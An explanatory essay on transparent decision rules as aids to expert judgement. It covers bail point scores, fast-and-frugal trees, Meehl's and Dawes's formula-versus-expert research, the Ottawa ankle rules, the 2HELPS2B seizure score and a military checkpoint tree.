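# Transparent decision rules as aids to expert judgement

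## What a transparent decision rule is and why experts are given one

A transparent decision rule has inputs, weights and cut-offs that are all visible, and few enough for its user to follow and apply by hand. Doctors can use such a rule to decide who needs an X-ray, and judges to decide which defendants to release before trial. The rule is usually an aid, and the expert makes the final decision. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have done well enough that letting experts overrule them now needs to be justified.

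In a bail hearing in the United States, for example, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the defendant without payment or set bail, a sum of money that many defendants cannot afford, so they wait for trial in jail. The judge weighs that burden against the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, known as failure to appear (FTA). Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, used the records of a large urban prosecutor's office to build a score for this risk from two facts about the defendant.

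| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 and over | 0 | | |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone whose total is below 3.5. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date scores 1 + 2 = 3 and is released. Among past defendants who scored 3 and were released, about 20% failed to appear. A 24-year-old with the same record scores 4, so the judge sets bail.

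This is a point score: it adds small whole numbers for the features a case has and compares the sum with a threshold. The same policy can be written as a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer either settles the decision or leads to the next question. The first question is whether the defendant has ever missed a court date; if not, the defendant is released. The second is whether the defendant is under 31; if so, bail is set. The third is whether the defendant is 51 or over; if so, the defendant is released. The last question, for defendants aged 31 to 50 with at least one missed date, is whether they have missed two or more; if so, bail is set, and if not, they are released. The tree and the score give the same decision for every possible defendant, but the tree needs only one question for anyone who has never missed a court date.

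A rule list, which is a little less restrictive, is a series of if–then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. A single statement can combine several conditions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a three-rule example that predicts reoffending from only age and the number of past crimes.

Jung and colleagues describe their rules as fast, frugal and clear. An expert can apply them without a computer, they need little information (in medicine, fewer tests), and anyone who wants to dispute a decision can see the grounds for it. Some experts may already decide in a similar way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that Dhami and Ayton modelled British bail decisions with fast-and-frugal trees in 2001 and found that judges relied on a few cues in a consistent order. Such a tree describes how judges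 decide, including their mistakes, whereas the bail score above is based on what defendants went on to do.

### Transparent, or explained afterwards

A model is a black box if its users cannot follow how it works, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Software can attach an explanation to such a model's output, but Rudin, a computer scientist who opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions, argues that this does not make the model transparent, because the explanation is a second model imitating the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, then it wrongly explains the other 10%, and the judge cannot tell which cases those are. Even an imitation that gives nearly all the same answers may use different facts to reach them.

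The two-factor score needs no second model. A judge can see at a glance that it leaves out the current charge, and can then consider whether the charge makes this defendant more likely to flee.

### Formulas against experts

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published what seems to be the earliest comparison of expert forecasts with a simple tally in 1928, using men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work record, and counted how many were favourable in each man's case. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors went back to crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the tally, and their predictions of failure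 were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychologist Paul Meehl later took these figures from Burgess. Recht instead gives the tally's accuracy as 86% for success and 51% for failure, which would make it at least as accurate as both psychiatrists on both kinds of forecast. With either set of figures, the psychiatrists had an advantage because they could set doubtful cases aside, while the tally covered everyone.

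In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl generalized such contests by asking whether clinical or statistical prediction is right more often when a decision has a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of facts about the person. In clinical prediction the expert combines the facts in his or her head, while in statistical prediction a formula or a table of past rates combines them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Pollock reproduces the passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, including Meehl's caution that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

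Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies from medicine, mental health, education, business and criminal justice. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the expert in 8, where "clearly" means a gap of about 60% correct against 50%. The other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the expert had all the information used in the formula and more. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight studies where the expert did better, hoping to find a field where clinicians excel, but found none. Because a formula usually costs less to run, they think it fair to count the ties in its favour as well.

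The formula does not even have to be a good one. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts with formulas whose weights nobody had optimised. One case was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students later (0 is no relation, 1 a perfect one). Dawes put test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college on a common scale and simply added them up, and the sum correlated .48. Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the size of that gap deserves little trust. But the equal-weight sum beat the average human judge in all five of the data sets that Dawes reported:

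| What the judges predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (clinical psychologists) | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois students) | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon students) | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings (admissions committee) | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
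| Values of ellipses (laboratory subjects) | .84 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, chose the size of each weight at random but fixed beforehand whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The signs turned out to matter more than the sizes. Two weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people in much the same order as long as the signs agree. A point score simple enough to add up by hand can therefore work, since rounding a weight of 2.3 down to 2 changes few decisions. Crude weights do lose some accuracy. On the psychiatric diagnoses, equal weighting lost two-thirds of the regression's advantage over the psychologists, and Grove and Meehl, drawing on many more studies, found that unweighted sums did worse than properly weighted ones.

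Dawes argues that experts lose to such simple arithmetic because they know what to look for but are bad at putting it together. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them. Experts are also inconsistent. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* reports that nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers on separate occasions contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time.

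Recht thinks the formula's advantage is close to a matter of definition. Put everyone with the same recorded facts into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group who miss court. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* and pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² for those who miss and *p*² for those who appear. The average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.2, forecasting 0.2 for everybody costs 0.16 per person. A judge who wavers between 0.1 and 0.3, for reasons unconnected with who turns up, pays 0.17. Nobody who works only from the recorded facts can beat the group's true rate, so once all sides agree to grade by averages, a table of past rates is very hard to improve on. The catch is that the future has to resemble the past. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within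 years.

### The broken leg

The argument also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded facts. Meehl supplied the standard counterexample. A table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that the professor has a broken leg this Friday will rightly lower the forecast to nearly zero. A broken-leg case is one in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. Such cases are the classic reason for keeping a human in charge of a rule. At a bail hearing, for example, a 60-year-old with a clean record would score 0, even if the judge knew that the defendant had bought a one-way ticket abroad the day before.

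Meehl accepted the example but said that somebody has to count how often experts are right when they declare an exception. If they do worse than the table, the exceptions should stop. Experts did poorly in the early counts. In a study by Melton, which Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors forecast the college grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. The table did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they had it. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) suggests that the counsellors failed to beat the formula because experts put too much weight on their own judgement and too little on the statistics.

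Most extra information is also unlike a broken leg, which is rare, easy to verify and almost conclusive. A good impression at interview has none of those qualities, but it can feel just as much like knowledge to the interviewer. In 1943, Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and school rank. The counsellors had those two facts, several more tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. They predicted the women's grades as accurately as the formula did, and the men's less accurately.

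People may abandon a rule that allows no exceptions once they see it make blunders. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", even though, to his knowledge, no clinician had ever outperformed it.

### Four roles for a rule

How far an expert can act on a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the rule doesn't account for, depends on how much authority the institution gives the rule. The institution can treat the rule as information only, as a recommendation, as a default that the expert may override for a stated reason, or as the only basis for the decision.

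If the bail score serves only as information, the judge sees a 4 on the file with no advice about what to do with it. The judge has to know what risk a 4 represents and then combine it with everything else in the case, which experts do badly. Professionals often defend this arrangement by saying that they use both a formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl call that an evasion, because in each case someone still has to combine the facts by one method or the other.

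When the score is used as a recommendation, it comes with an action, "set bail", which the judge may ignore without giving reasons. An override is a decision that departs from the rule's recommendation. The judge's job here is to notice the few cases that call for one. A judge can fail by overriding too often, as Melton's counsellors did, or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

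Judges have more work to do when the score is a default that they can override only by stating a reason. A judge who departs from the score has to write down why, which lets a reader tell a specific fact ("has a plane ticket") from an impression ("seemed unreliable"). The written reasons also provide the record needed for Meehl's count of exceptions. However, busy judges may write stock phrases instead of real reasons.

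When the rule alone determines the decision, the expert's work moves to an earlier stage, which involves choosing the inputs, coding them accurately and keeping the rule up to date. Recht's example is a tax credit, where income and expenses either meet the threshold or do not. A rule can also be combined with human judgement. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula to reject applicants below a cut-off and had people choose among the rest.

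Research on prediction does not by itself justify letting a rule alone decide. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) considers doctors who must follow clinical guidelines and objects that psychologists have compared experts with rules only in assessing risk. Doctors must also choose a treatment, and more accurate forecasts of illness do not show that compulsory guidelines lead to better choices. Recht also warns that people who spend their days deferring to rules gradually lose the expertise they would need to correct them. However, accuracy is a reason to leave the expert a say only if expert and rule together decide better than either does alone, which is called complementarity.

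### Measuring the mistakes

An example with five imaginary defendants illustrates the usual measures. A judge releases all five. The two who miss court had scores of 4 and 2, and the three who appear had scores of 3, 1 and 0.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. In this example, we can pair someone who missed court with someone who appeared in six ways. The person who missed court has the higher score in five of those pairs and the lower score in the other (2 against 3), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a score that ranked every pair correctly would give 1. In 21 public data sets, Jung and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.87 for point scores with at most five features, against 0.92 for random forests, a complex method that pools the votes of many decision trees.

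The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but a court has to choose one. If the judge releases everyone who scores below 3.5, only the defendant with a 4 faces bail. The defendant with a 2 goes free and misses court. This is a false negative, meaning that the rule classed someone as safe who went on to do harm. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 avoids that mistake, but the defendant with a 3 then faces bail and perhaps jail, although he or she would have come back to court. This is a false positive. No threshold avoids both mistakes for these five people, so the court has to decide how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one missed court date.

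These calculations were possible only because the judge released everyone. Real records show only the outcome of the decision actually taken, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Suppose ten defendants score 4, and the judge releases the five who brought a relative to court. One of the five fails to appear, so the records show a failure rate of 20% for a score of 4. Nobody knows what the other five would have done, so the true rate for all ten could be anywhere from 10%, if all five would have appeared, to 60%, if none would have. The court's records would be the same whether the judge chose well, using information that the score lacks, or jailed five people unnecessarily.

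## Ankle X-rays, seizure monitoring and military checkpoints

A hospital can X-ray every injured ankle and see which ones are broken, whereas a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Many emergency departments used to X-ray almost every injured ankle. Fewer than 15% of the X-rays show a fracture, according to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, so most patients wait for an X-ray that does not change their treatment.

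### The Ottawa ankle rules

The Ottawa ankle rules identify the patients who can safely go without an X-ray. An adult with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray if at least one of these is true:

- It hurts when the doctor presses the tip of the outer ankle bone or the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of the fibula, the bone above it.
- It hurts when the doctor presses the same places on the inner side, along the tibia.
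- The patient could not put weight on the foot right after the injury and cannot take four steps in the emergency department.

A patient with pain in the middle of the foot needs a foot X-ray if the base of the fifth metatarsal (on the outer edge) or the navicular (on the inner side) is tender, or if the patient cannot walk as described above.

Ian Stiell, an emergency physician in Ottawa, and colleagues published the first version of the Ottawa ankle rules in 1992. Doctors at two hospitals recorded 32 findings on each of 750 injured adults before anyone took an X-ray. The researchers kept findings that predicted fractures and that different doctors recorded the same way. They then looked for a short combination of these findings that would identify every patient with an important fracture. The first version also required an X-ray for anyone aged 55 or over, a condition the researchers dropped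 after further testing.

The first controlled trial, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), found that ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a university hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at a community hospital that did not. All 93 fractures used to check the rules were in patients who met the criteria for an X-ray, but with so few cases, the rules could still miss as many as 5% of ankle fractures.

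*Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) then tested the rules in eight Canadian hospitals with 12,777 patients. More than 200 doctors learned the rules from a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters, and remained free to decide whom to X-ray. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% before the rules to 60.9% after. Among patients without a fracture, those who had no X-ray left about half an hour sooner, and their care cost about $90 less.

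A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a general trend towards fewer X-rays, but a French randomised trial makes that explanation unlikely. Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues (1997), in *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France*, tested teaching sessions and printed materials in five Paris hospitals. X-ray use fell from 98% to 76% of patients where doctors received the training and stayed at 99% where they did not.

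The evidence on missed fractures is weaker. Stiell and colleagues concluded that the rules did not increase them, but had no data on missed fractures from before the rules came in. They did follow up by telephone with patients who had left without a known fracture. Of 1,301 who had not been X-rayed, seven (0.5%) turned out to have a fracture, compared with three (0.4%) of 732 who had been X-rayed. All ten fractures healed without lasting effects.

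In six of the seven patients who went without an X-ray, the doctor had misread the rules or not used them. In the seventh, the doctor had applied them correctly, but the ankle was badly swollen. In about 5% of cases, doctors ordered X-rays that the rules did not call for, mainly because of swelling, and this found six fractures among the 1,090 in the study. Overriding the rules to order an extra X-ray therefore added few X-rays and sometimes helped, while most of the missed fractures happened because doctors skipped an X-ray that the rules required.

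Stiell and colleagues also list patients for whom the rules may be unreliable, such as people who are drunk, have another painful injury, have lost feeling in the leg or do not share a language with the doctor. These are Meehl's broken-leg cases, identified in advance so that doctors do not have to improvise exceptions.

Doctors seem to miss more fractures without the rules. In *Sensitivity of the Ottawa rules* (1995), all 484 patients had an X-ray, and following the rules would have led to X-rays for 94.6% of the ankle fractures. The doctors suspected only 69% of them. That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who would probably X-ray many patients without suspecting a fracture.

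Later reviews disagree about sensitivity, the share of fractures for which the rules call for an X-ray. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, while an earlier review they cite, by Beckenkamp and colleagues, found 99.4%. Much of the gap comes from one Turkish study, which accounts for 83 of the 130 missed fractures in the pooled data. Its doctors appear to have used altered criteria and counted foot fractures. Without that study, the pooled sensitivity is about 96%.

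The rules are much worse at identifying patients without a fracture. Gomes and colleagues put specificity, the share of these patients who avoid an X-ray under the rules, at only 25%. If 15 of 100 patients have a fracture, about 21 of the other 85 would avoid an X-ray. At that fracture rate, doctors would miss one fracture in about 1,100 patients if sensitivity is 99.4%, but more than one in every 100 if it is 91%.

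### Doctors who forget the rules or ignore them

In *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004) surveyed Canadian emergency doctors. Of those who replied, 90% said they used the rules always or most of the time. The survey then listed the five components of the rules mixed with five plausible false ones, and only 31% of the doctors picked all five correct components and no false ones.

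The problem is probably smaller at the bedside than the survey suggests. Doctors in the eight-hospital trial, who had a pocket card and a form to fill in, interpreted the rules correctly about 97% of the time. This suggests that a card is worth using even for a rule this short. A mnemonic may also help. In a Montreal children's hospital, staff who learned the rules with one scored 7.8 out of 10 on the foot rule five to nine months later, compared with 6.5 for staff who had only the standard description.

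Many doctors also weigh other factors alongside the rules. In the same survey, 42% said they decided mainly by the rule, another 42% also considered a few other factors, and 15% treated the rule as one factor among many. Syrowatka (2012) found much the same in *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians' Radiography Decisions*, where doctors judging written cases mostly agreed with the rule but gave moderate weight to findings outside it. Brehaut and colleagues suspect that some of these extra factors are inappropriate, since the rule alone could reasonably settle the matter. But the fractures that doctors found because of swelling suggest that this factor, at least, is worth keeping.

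Teaching the rules does not always change what doctors do. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 attempts to get doctors to use these and similar rules. After three rounds of teaching, guidelines and feedback in Edmonton, X-ray use was 92%, compared with 93% in hospitals with less intensive teaching. In Ontario, ankle X-rays fell in only one of three groups of hospitals. The training in Paris had worked, but X-ray use gradually rose back to 83% once posters were the only reminder.

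At a Boston clinic, pop-up reminders in patients' electronic records raised documented use of the ankle rule from 62% to 93%, yet the share of patients who had an ankle X-ray was higher with the reminders (64% against 49%). One possible explanation is that a doctor who already wants an X-ray can record some tenderness to satisfy the form. Two hospitals in Adelaide combined reminders with meetings, local agreement and feedback on each department's performance. Documented use rose, and X-rays fell from 96% to 87% of patients at one hospital and from 91% to 79% at the other.

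Doctors may order the X-ray anyway because the machine is close by and they fear a lawsuit if they miss a fracture. Bachmann and ter Riet (2004) reply that society should decide which tests to offer at which stage. A doctor who followed an agreed rule would then have little to fear from a court. They seem right about the incentive, since an individual doctor gains almost nothing from skipping an X-ray and takes the blame if a fracture is missed.

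### A point score for seizures

Critically ill patients often have seizures that nobody at the bedside can see. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* says that doctors relying on observation alone miss more than 75% of seizures in these patients. Staff can detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Monitoring everyone for days would take more equipment and trained staff than most hospitals have.

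*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) introduces 2HELPS2B, a point score for identifying which patients need the longest seizure monitoring. Its weights come from integer optimisation, a method that searches directly for the best small whole numbers. The letters and numbers in the name stand for the score's six items.

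| Part of the name | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | Any repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

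A hypothetical patient has bleeding in the brain and had a seizure before she arrived. Her EEG shows discharges on the left side, repeating once a second. She scores 1 for the seizure, 1 for the one-sided discharges and nothing for the other items. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* lists a 27% risk of a seizure within 72 hours for a total of 2. If the discharges sped up to three a second, her score would be 3 and her risk 50%. The risk is 5% for a patient with 0 points and more than 95% for one with 6 or 7.

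The neurologist still does most of the skilled work. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which describes the collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital behind the seizure score, notes that neurologists train extensively to recognise these patterns. The score is used only for the adding up, which Dawes thought experts do badly.

The researchers developed the 2HELPS2B score on 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients. HealthDay's *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reports an AUC of 0.819 and an average gap of 2.7 percentage points between predicted and actual risk. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested the score on 2,111 other patients and calculated how long patients with each score needed monitoring before their remaining risk of a seizure fell below about 5%.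 One hour was enough for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for a score of 2 or more.

That would greatly shorten monitoring for low-scoring patients. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss randomised trial of 364 patients in which continuous monitoring lasted 30 to 48 hours. But Struck and colleagues derived their recommended hours from past recordings and did not measure a change in what hospitals do. A good AUC also doesn't show that neurologists decide better with the score than without it. In the Swiss trial, continuous monitoring found more seizure activity than two 20-minute recordings, yet about as many patients in each group had died after six months. Shorter monitoring might therefore do little harm, but better targeting might also save few lives.

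### A tree for military checkpoints

A soldier at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a suicide attacker or a family. Keller and Katsikopoulos, who study simple decision rules, published a fast-and-frugal tree for this decision in 2016. It has three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat them as civilians. If the driver is alone, go on.
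2. Does the vehicle slow down or stop? If not, treat the driver as an attacker. If it does, go on.
3. Is there any other sign of a threat, such as a warning about this type of car? If so, treat the driver as an attacker, and if not, as a civilian.

A car with a driver and two passengers passes at the first question, even if it fails to brake. A lone driver who brakes passes only if the soldier has no other reason for alarm.

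Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the tree to reports of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan in which troops had acted to protect themselves. The soldiers' actual decisions had led to 204 civilian casualties. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) reports an estimate that the tree would have prevented more than 60% of these casualties.

That estimate comes from a retrospective comparison, in which the researchers applied the tree to old records and compared its answers with what people had done. This cannot show whether frightened soldiers would follow the tree. It also assumes the reports are accurate, although soldiers wrote them after the event, and a soldier who had fired at a car could have a reason to remember that it did not slow down. The records also leave out the many cars that passed without incident, so they are a poor guide to how often the tree would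 raise a false alarm on an ordinary day.

Old records also cannot show how attackers would respond to the rule. An attacker who learned the first question could defeat the tree by bringing a passenger, and a rule simple enough for soldiers to remember is easy for an enemy to learn. The reduction in civilian casualties would be worth much less if more attacks succeeded. The medical rules do not have this problem, because ankle injuries do not change in response to a rule and patients have no reason to hide their seizures.

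### How to build a fast-and-frugal tree

In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) divide building a fast-and-frugal tree into four tasks: choosing the questions, setting a cut-off for each, ordering them and deciding which answer ends the search. Their free software does all four using a table of past cases, although simpler methods need only pencil and paper.

The software measures each question by its sensitivity and specificity. At a checkpoint, sensitivity is the share of attackers that soldiers would treat as attackers, and specificity is the share of civilians they would let through. For a numerical fact such as age, the software tries about 20 cut-offs and keeps the one with the highest average of the two measures. It then ranks the questions by that average and keeps at most the top four.

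Each question is ranked separately from the others. This can miss a fact that matters only in combination with another, but it also makes the tree less likely to fit chance patterns in small data sets. A more complex variant recalculates the cut-offs and the ranking after each question, using only the cases still undecided.

The choice of exits controls the balance between misses (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives). Every question except the last has one exit, which can lead to either decision, so three questions in a fixed order allow four different trees. The checkpoint questions can be reduced to whether the driver is alone, whether the car fails to slow down, and whether there is some other threat. Each of these warning signs is either present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations.

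| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Soldiers treat the driver as an attacker if | Combinations treated as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Attacker | any sign is present | 7 of 8 |
| Attacker | Civilian | the driver is alone, or both other signs are present | 5 of 8 |
| Civilian | Attacker | the driver is alone and at least one other sign is present | 3 of 8 |
| Civilian | Civilian | all three signs are present | 1 of 8 |

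The actual checkpoint tree is in the third row. Every combination that counts as an attack in one row also counts as an attack in the rows above it. Moving up the table can therefore only reduce misses and can only add false alarms. Wang and colleagues report a general proof that, other things being equal, a tree with earlier alarm exits is always more likely to raise the alarm.

The ankle rule has the same form as the top row, since any one finding leads to an X-ray. This gives it high sensitivity and low specificity, which suits a decision where a false alarm wastes half an hour and a miss leaves someone walking on a broken ankle. At a checkpoint, a tree of this form would put many civilians in danger.

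To choose among the trees, Phillips and colleagues let the user set a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and pick the tree with the highest value of

*w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity

When *w* is 0.5, the two count equally, and a higher *w* favours trees that miss fewer attackers. An army would have to choose *w* before building the tree, just as a court has to choose the threshold for a bail score.

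When a decision tree stops early, later facts cannot change its answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman assessed with a tree for heart disease. The tree uses a heart scan first, then the type of chest pain, then the number of major vessels visible on a moving X-ray. Her scan is normal and her chest pain is atypical, so the tree classes her as low-risk at the second step. The third result would have indicated high risk, and a regression that includes it gives her a 70.7% chance of disease. Still, across ten data sets, the researchers' trees predicted new cases about as well as regression and random forests did.

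### Feedback, agreed outcomes and further tests

The ankle rules had unusually good conditions. Doctors agree on what counts as an important fracture (in these trials, one more than 3 mm across), and an X-ray shows the same day whether the patient has one. A missed fracture can still be found later, because the patient will still be in pain after a week and can come back. Stiell and colleagues tell doctors to ask patients to return if they have not improved in five to seven days. A false alarm harms almost nobody, because doctors use the rule only to decide who gets an X-ray, which is cheap.

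The checkpoint has an agreed outcome, which soldiers may learn within seconds, but they cannot take back a shot. The tree's second question is the closest they have to a further test, and it gives the driver a chance to brake. Soldiers could make that test more informative by signalling earlier and from farther away, so that a confused driver has time to respond. This might save more civilians than a better way of combining the signs.

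A hospital gets good feedback on the seizure score only while it keeps monitoring patients. Once staff disconnect low-scoring patients after an hour, most later seizures in that group will go unseen, and the hospital has the same selective labels problem as a court. It could check the score by monitoring a small random sample of those patients for a full day.

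## A two-factor score for bail decisions

To check a bail score directly, a court would have to release defendants whom the judge wants to hold. Jung and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of their two-factor score from records of about 165,000 cases of non-violent offences that a large urban prosecutor's office charged between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of these defendants without bail, and 15% of that group later missed a court date. Of the defendants who had to post bail, 45% got out before trial and 9% missed a court date. The 9% is low partly because people in jail cannot miss a hearing. Across all cases, about 13% of defendants missed a court date.

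### Select, regress and round

Jung and colleagues wanted a method that people with little statistical training could carry out with free software. The method is named after its three steps.

1. **Select.** Start with no facts about the case and add them one at a time, each time choosing the fact that most improves the fit to past cases. Stop at a small number, *k*.
2. **Regress.** Using only those *k* facts, fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. Jung and colleagues use a version called the lasso, which shrinks the weights and drops facts that help very little.
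3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest equals a chosen maximum, *M*, and round each to the nearest whole number.

In symbols, the points for fact *j* are

*w*ⱼ = round(*M* × *β*ⱼ / max|*β*ᵢ|)

where *β*ⱼ is the regression weight of fact *j* and max|*β*ᵢ| is the largest weight in the regression, ignoring minus signs. In a score for loan applicants that Jung and colleagues built as a second example, the weights for three categories of checking account were 0.30, 0.92 and 1.56, and 1.56 was the largest weight of all. With *M* = 3, the first becomes 3 × 0.30 / 1.56 = 0.58, which rounds to 1. The others become 2 and 3.

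If *M* is 1, every fact counts as plus one, minus one or zero, which is close to the equal weights that Dawes tested. The developer has to choose *k* and *M* by judgement, because more facts and finer points usually improve the fit but always make the rule harder to use. The developer also needs to know the field to divide numbers such as age into sensible bands before starting.

The seizure score's weights came from a more demanding method, integer optimisation. Jung and colleagues compared their method with SLIM, a leading program of that kind, on 21 data sets, running SLIM for up to six hours on each. SLIM found a provably best answer for only seven. Both methods classified 86% of cases correctly on average, and SLIM had almost no advantage even on those seven data sets.

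### From five facts to two

For the bail score, the software could choose from 64 recorded facts about the defendant and the charges. Jung and colleagues withheld race for legal and policy reasons, though they found that including it made little difference to accuracy. With *k* = 5 and *M* = 3, they got this score:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–25: 2; 26–30: 1 |
| Court dates missed before | One: 2; two or more: 3 |
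| Unstable housing | 3 |
| Main charge, in five groups | A: −2; B: −1; C: 1; D: 2; E: 2 |
| Type of defence lawyer | A: 2; B: −1; C: −3 |

Unstable housing adds as many points as two missed court dates. It predicts failure to appear, but a court that counted it would demand bail more often from poor defendants, who are the least able to pay. The score also assigns points by type of lawyer. Jung and colleagues do not name the types, but if one is a lawyer whom the defendant pays, these points would also favour people with money.

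After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only age and missed court dates, which people in the field generally accept as grounds for a bail decision. Poverty can still affect the score. If people without stable housing miss more court dates, they will have more missed dates on record at their next arrest.

Judges do not always welcome changes to what a score counts. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* (Ramey, 2020) describes a 25-point score that New York City introduced in late 2019. Its developers had removed arrests for low-level marijuana offences and fare-dodging, which slightly narrowed the racial gap in the score's recommendations but made it slightly less accurate. Judges objected that the city was putting a "policy thumb" on the data, and the developers put those arrests back into the score.

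Having settled on two facts, Jung and colleagues fitted the regression with narrow age bands and separate weights for one, two, three and four or more missed dates. Once they rounded the weights, many neighbouring bands had the same points and could merge. This gave the two-factor score, with 0 to 3 points for age and 0 to 3 for missed dates. With its release threshold of 3.5:

- A 19-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 3 + 0 = 3 and goes free.
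- A 33-year-old who has missed two scores 1 + 3 = 4 and has to post bail.
- A 55-year-old who has missed five scores 0 + 3 = 3 and goes free.

Many judges would object to the last result. It arises partly from the rounding, which gives five missed court dates the same score as two. Under this threshold, nobody over 50 has to post bail, and neither does anyone who has never missed a court date.

### Why so little accuracy is lost

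On the bail records, the two-factor score did about as well as a random forest that used all 64 facts. To find out how often simple scores do this well, Jung and colleagues applied their method to 21 public data sets from the University of California, Irvine. The tasks included telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones and benign breast masses from malignant ones. They chose tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the facts given, so their results do not extend to tasks like image recognition.

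Rules with at most five facts and three points per fact (average AUC 0.87) did as well as ordinary logistic regressions that used every available fact, 20 on average. Rounding the weights lowered performance by less than one percentage point on the same facts. Random forests did better, at 0.92, because they can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't. For example, in one data set the task is to predict whether White can win a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king. The value of the rook's position depends on where the kings are, so every method that just adds up points did badly.

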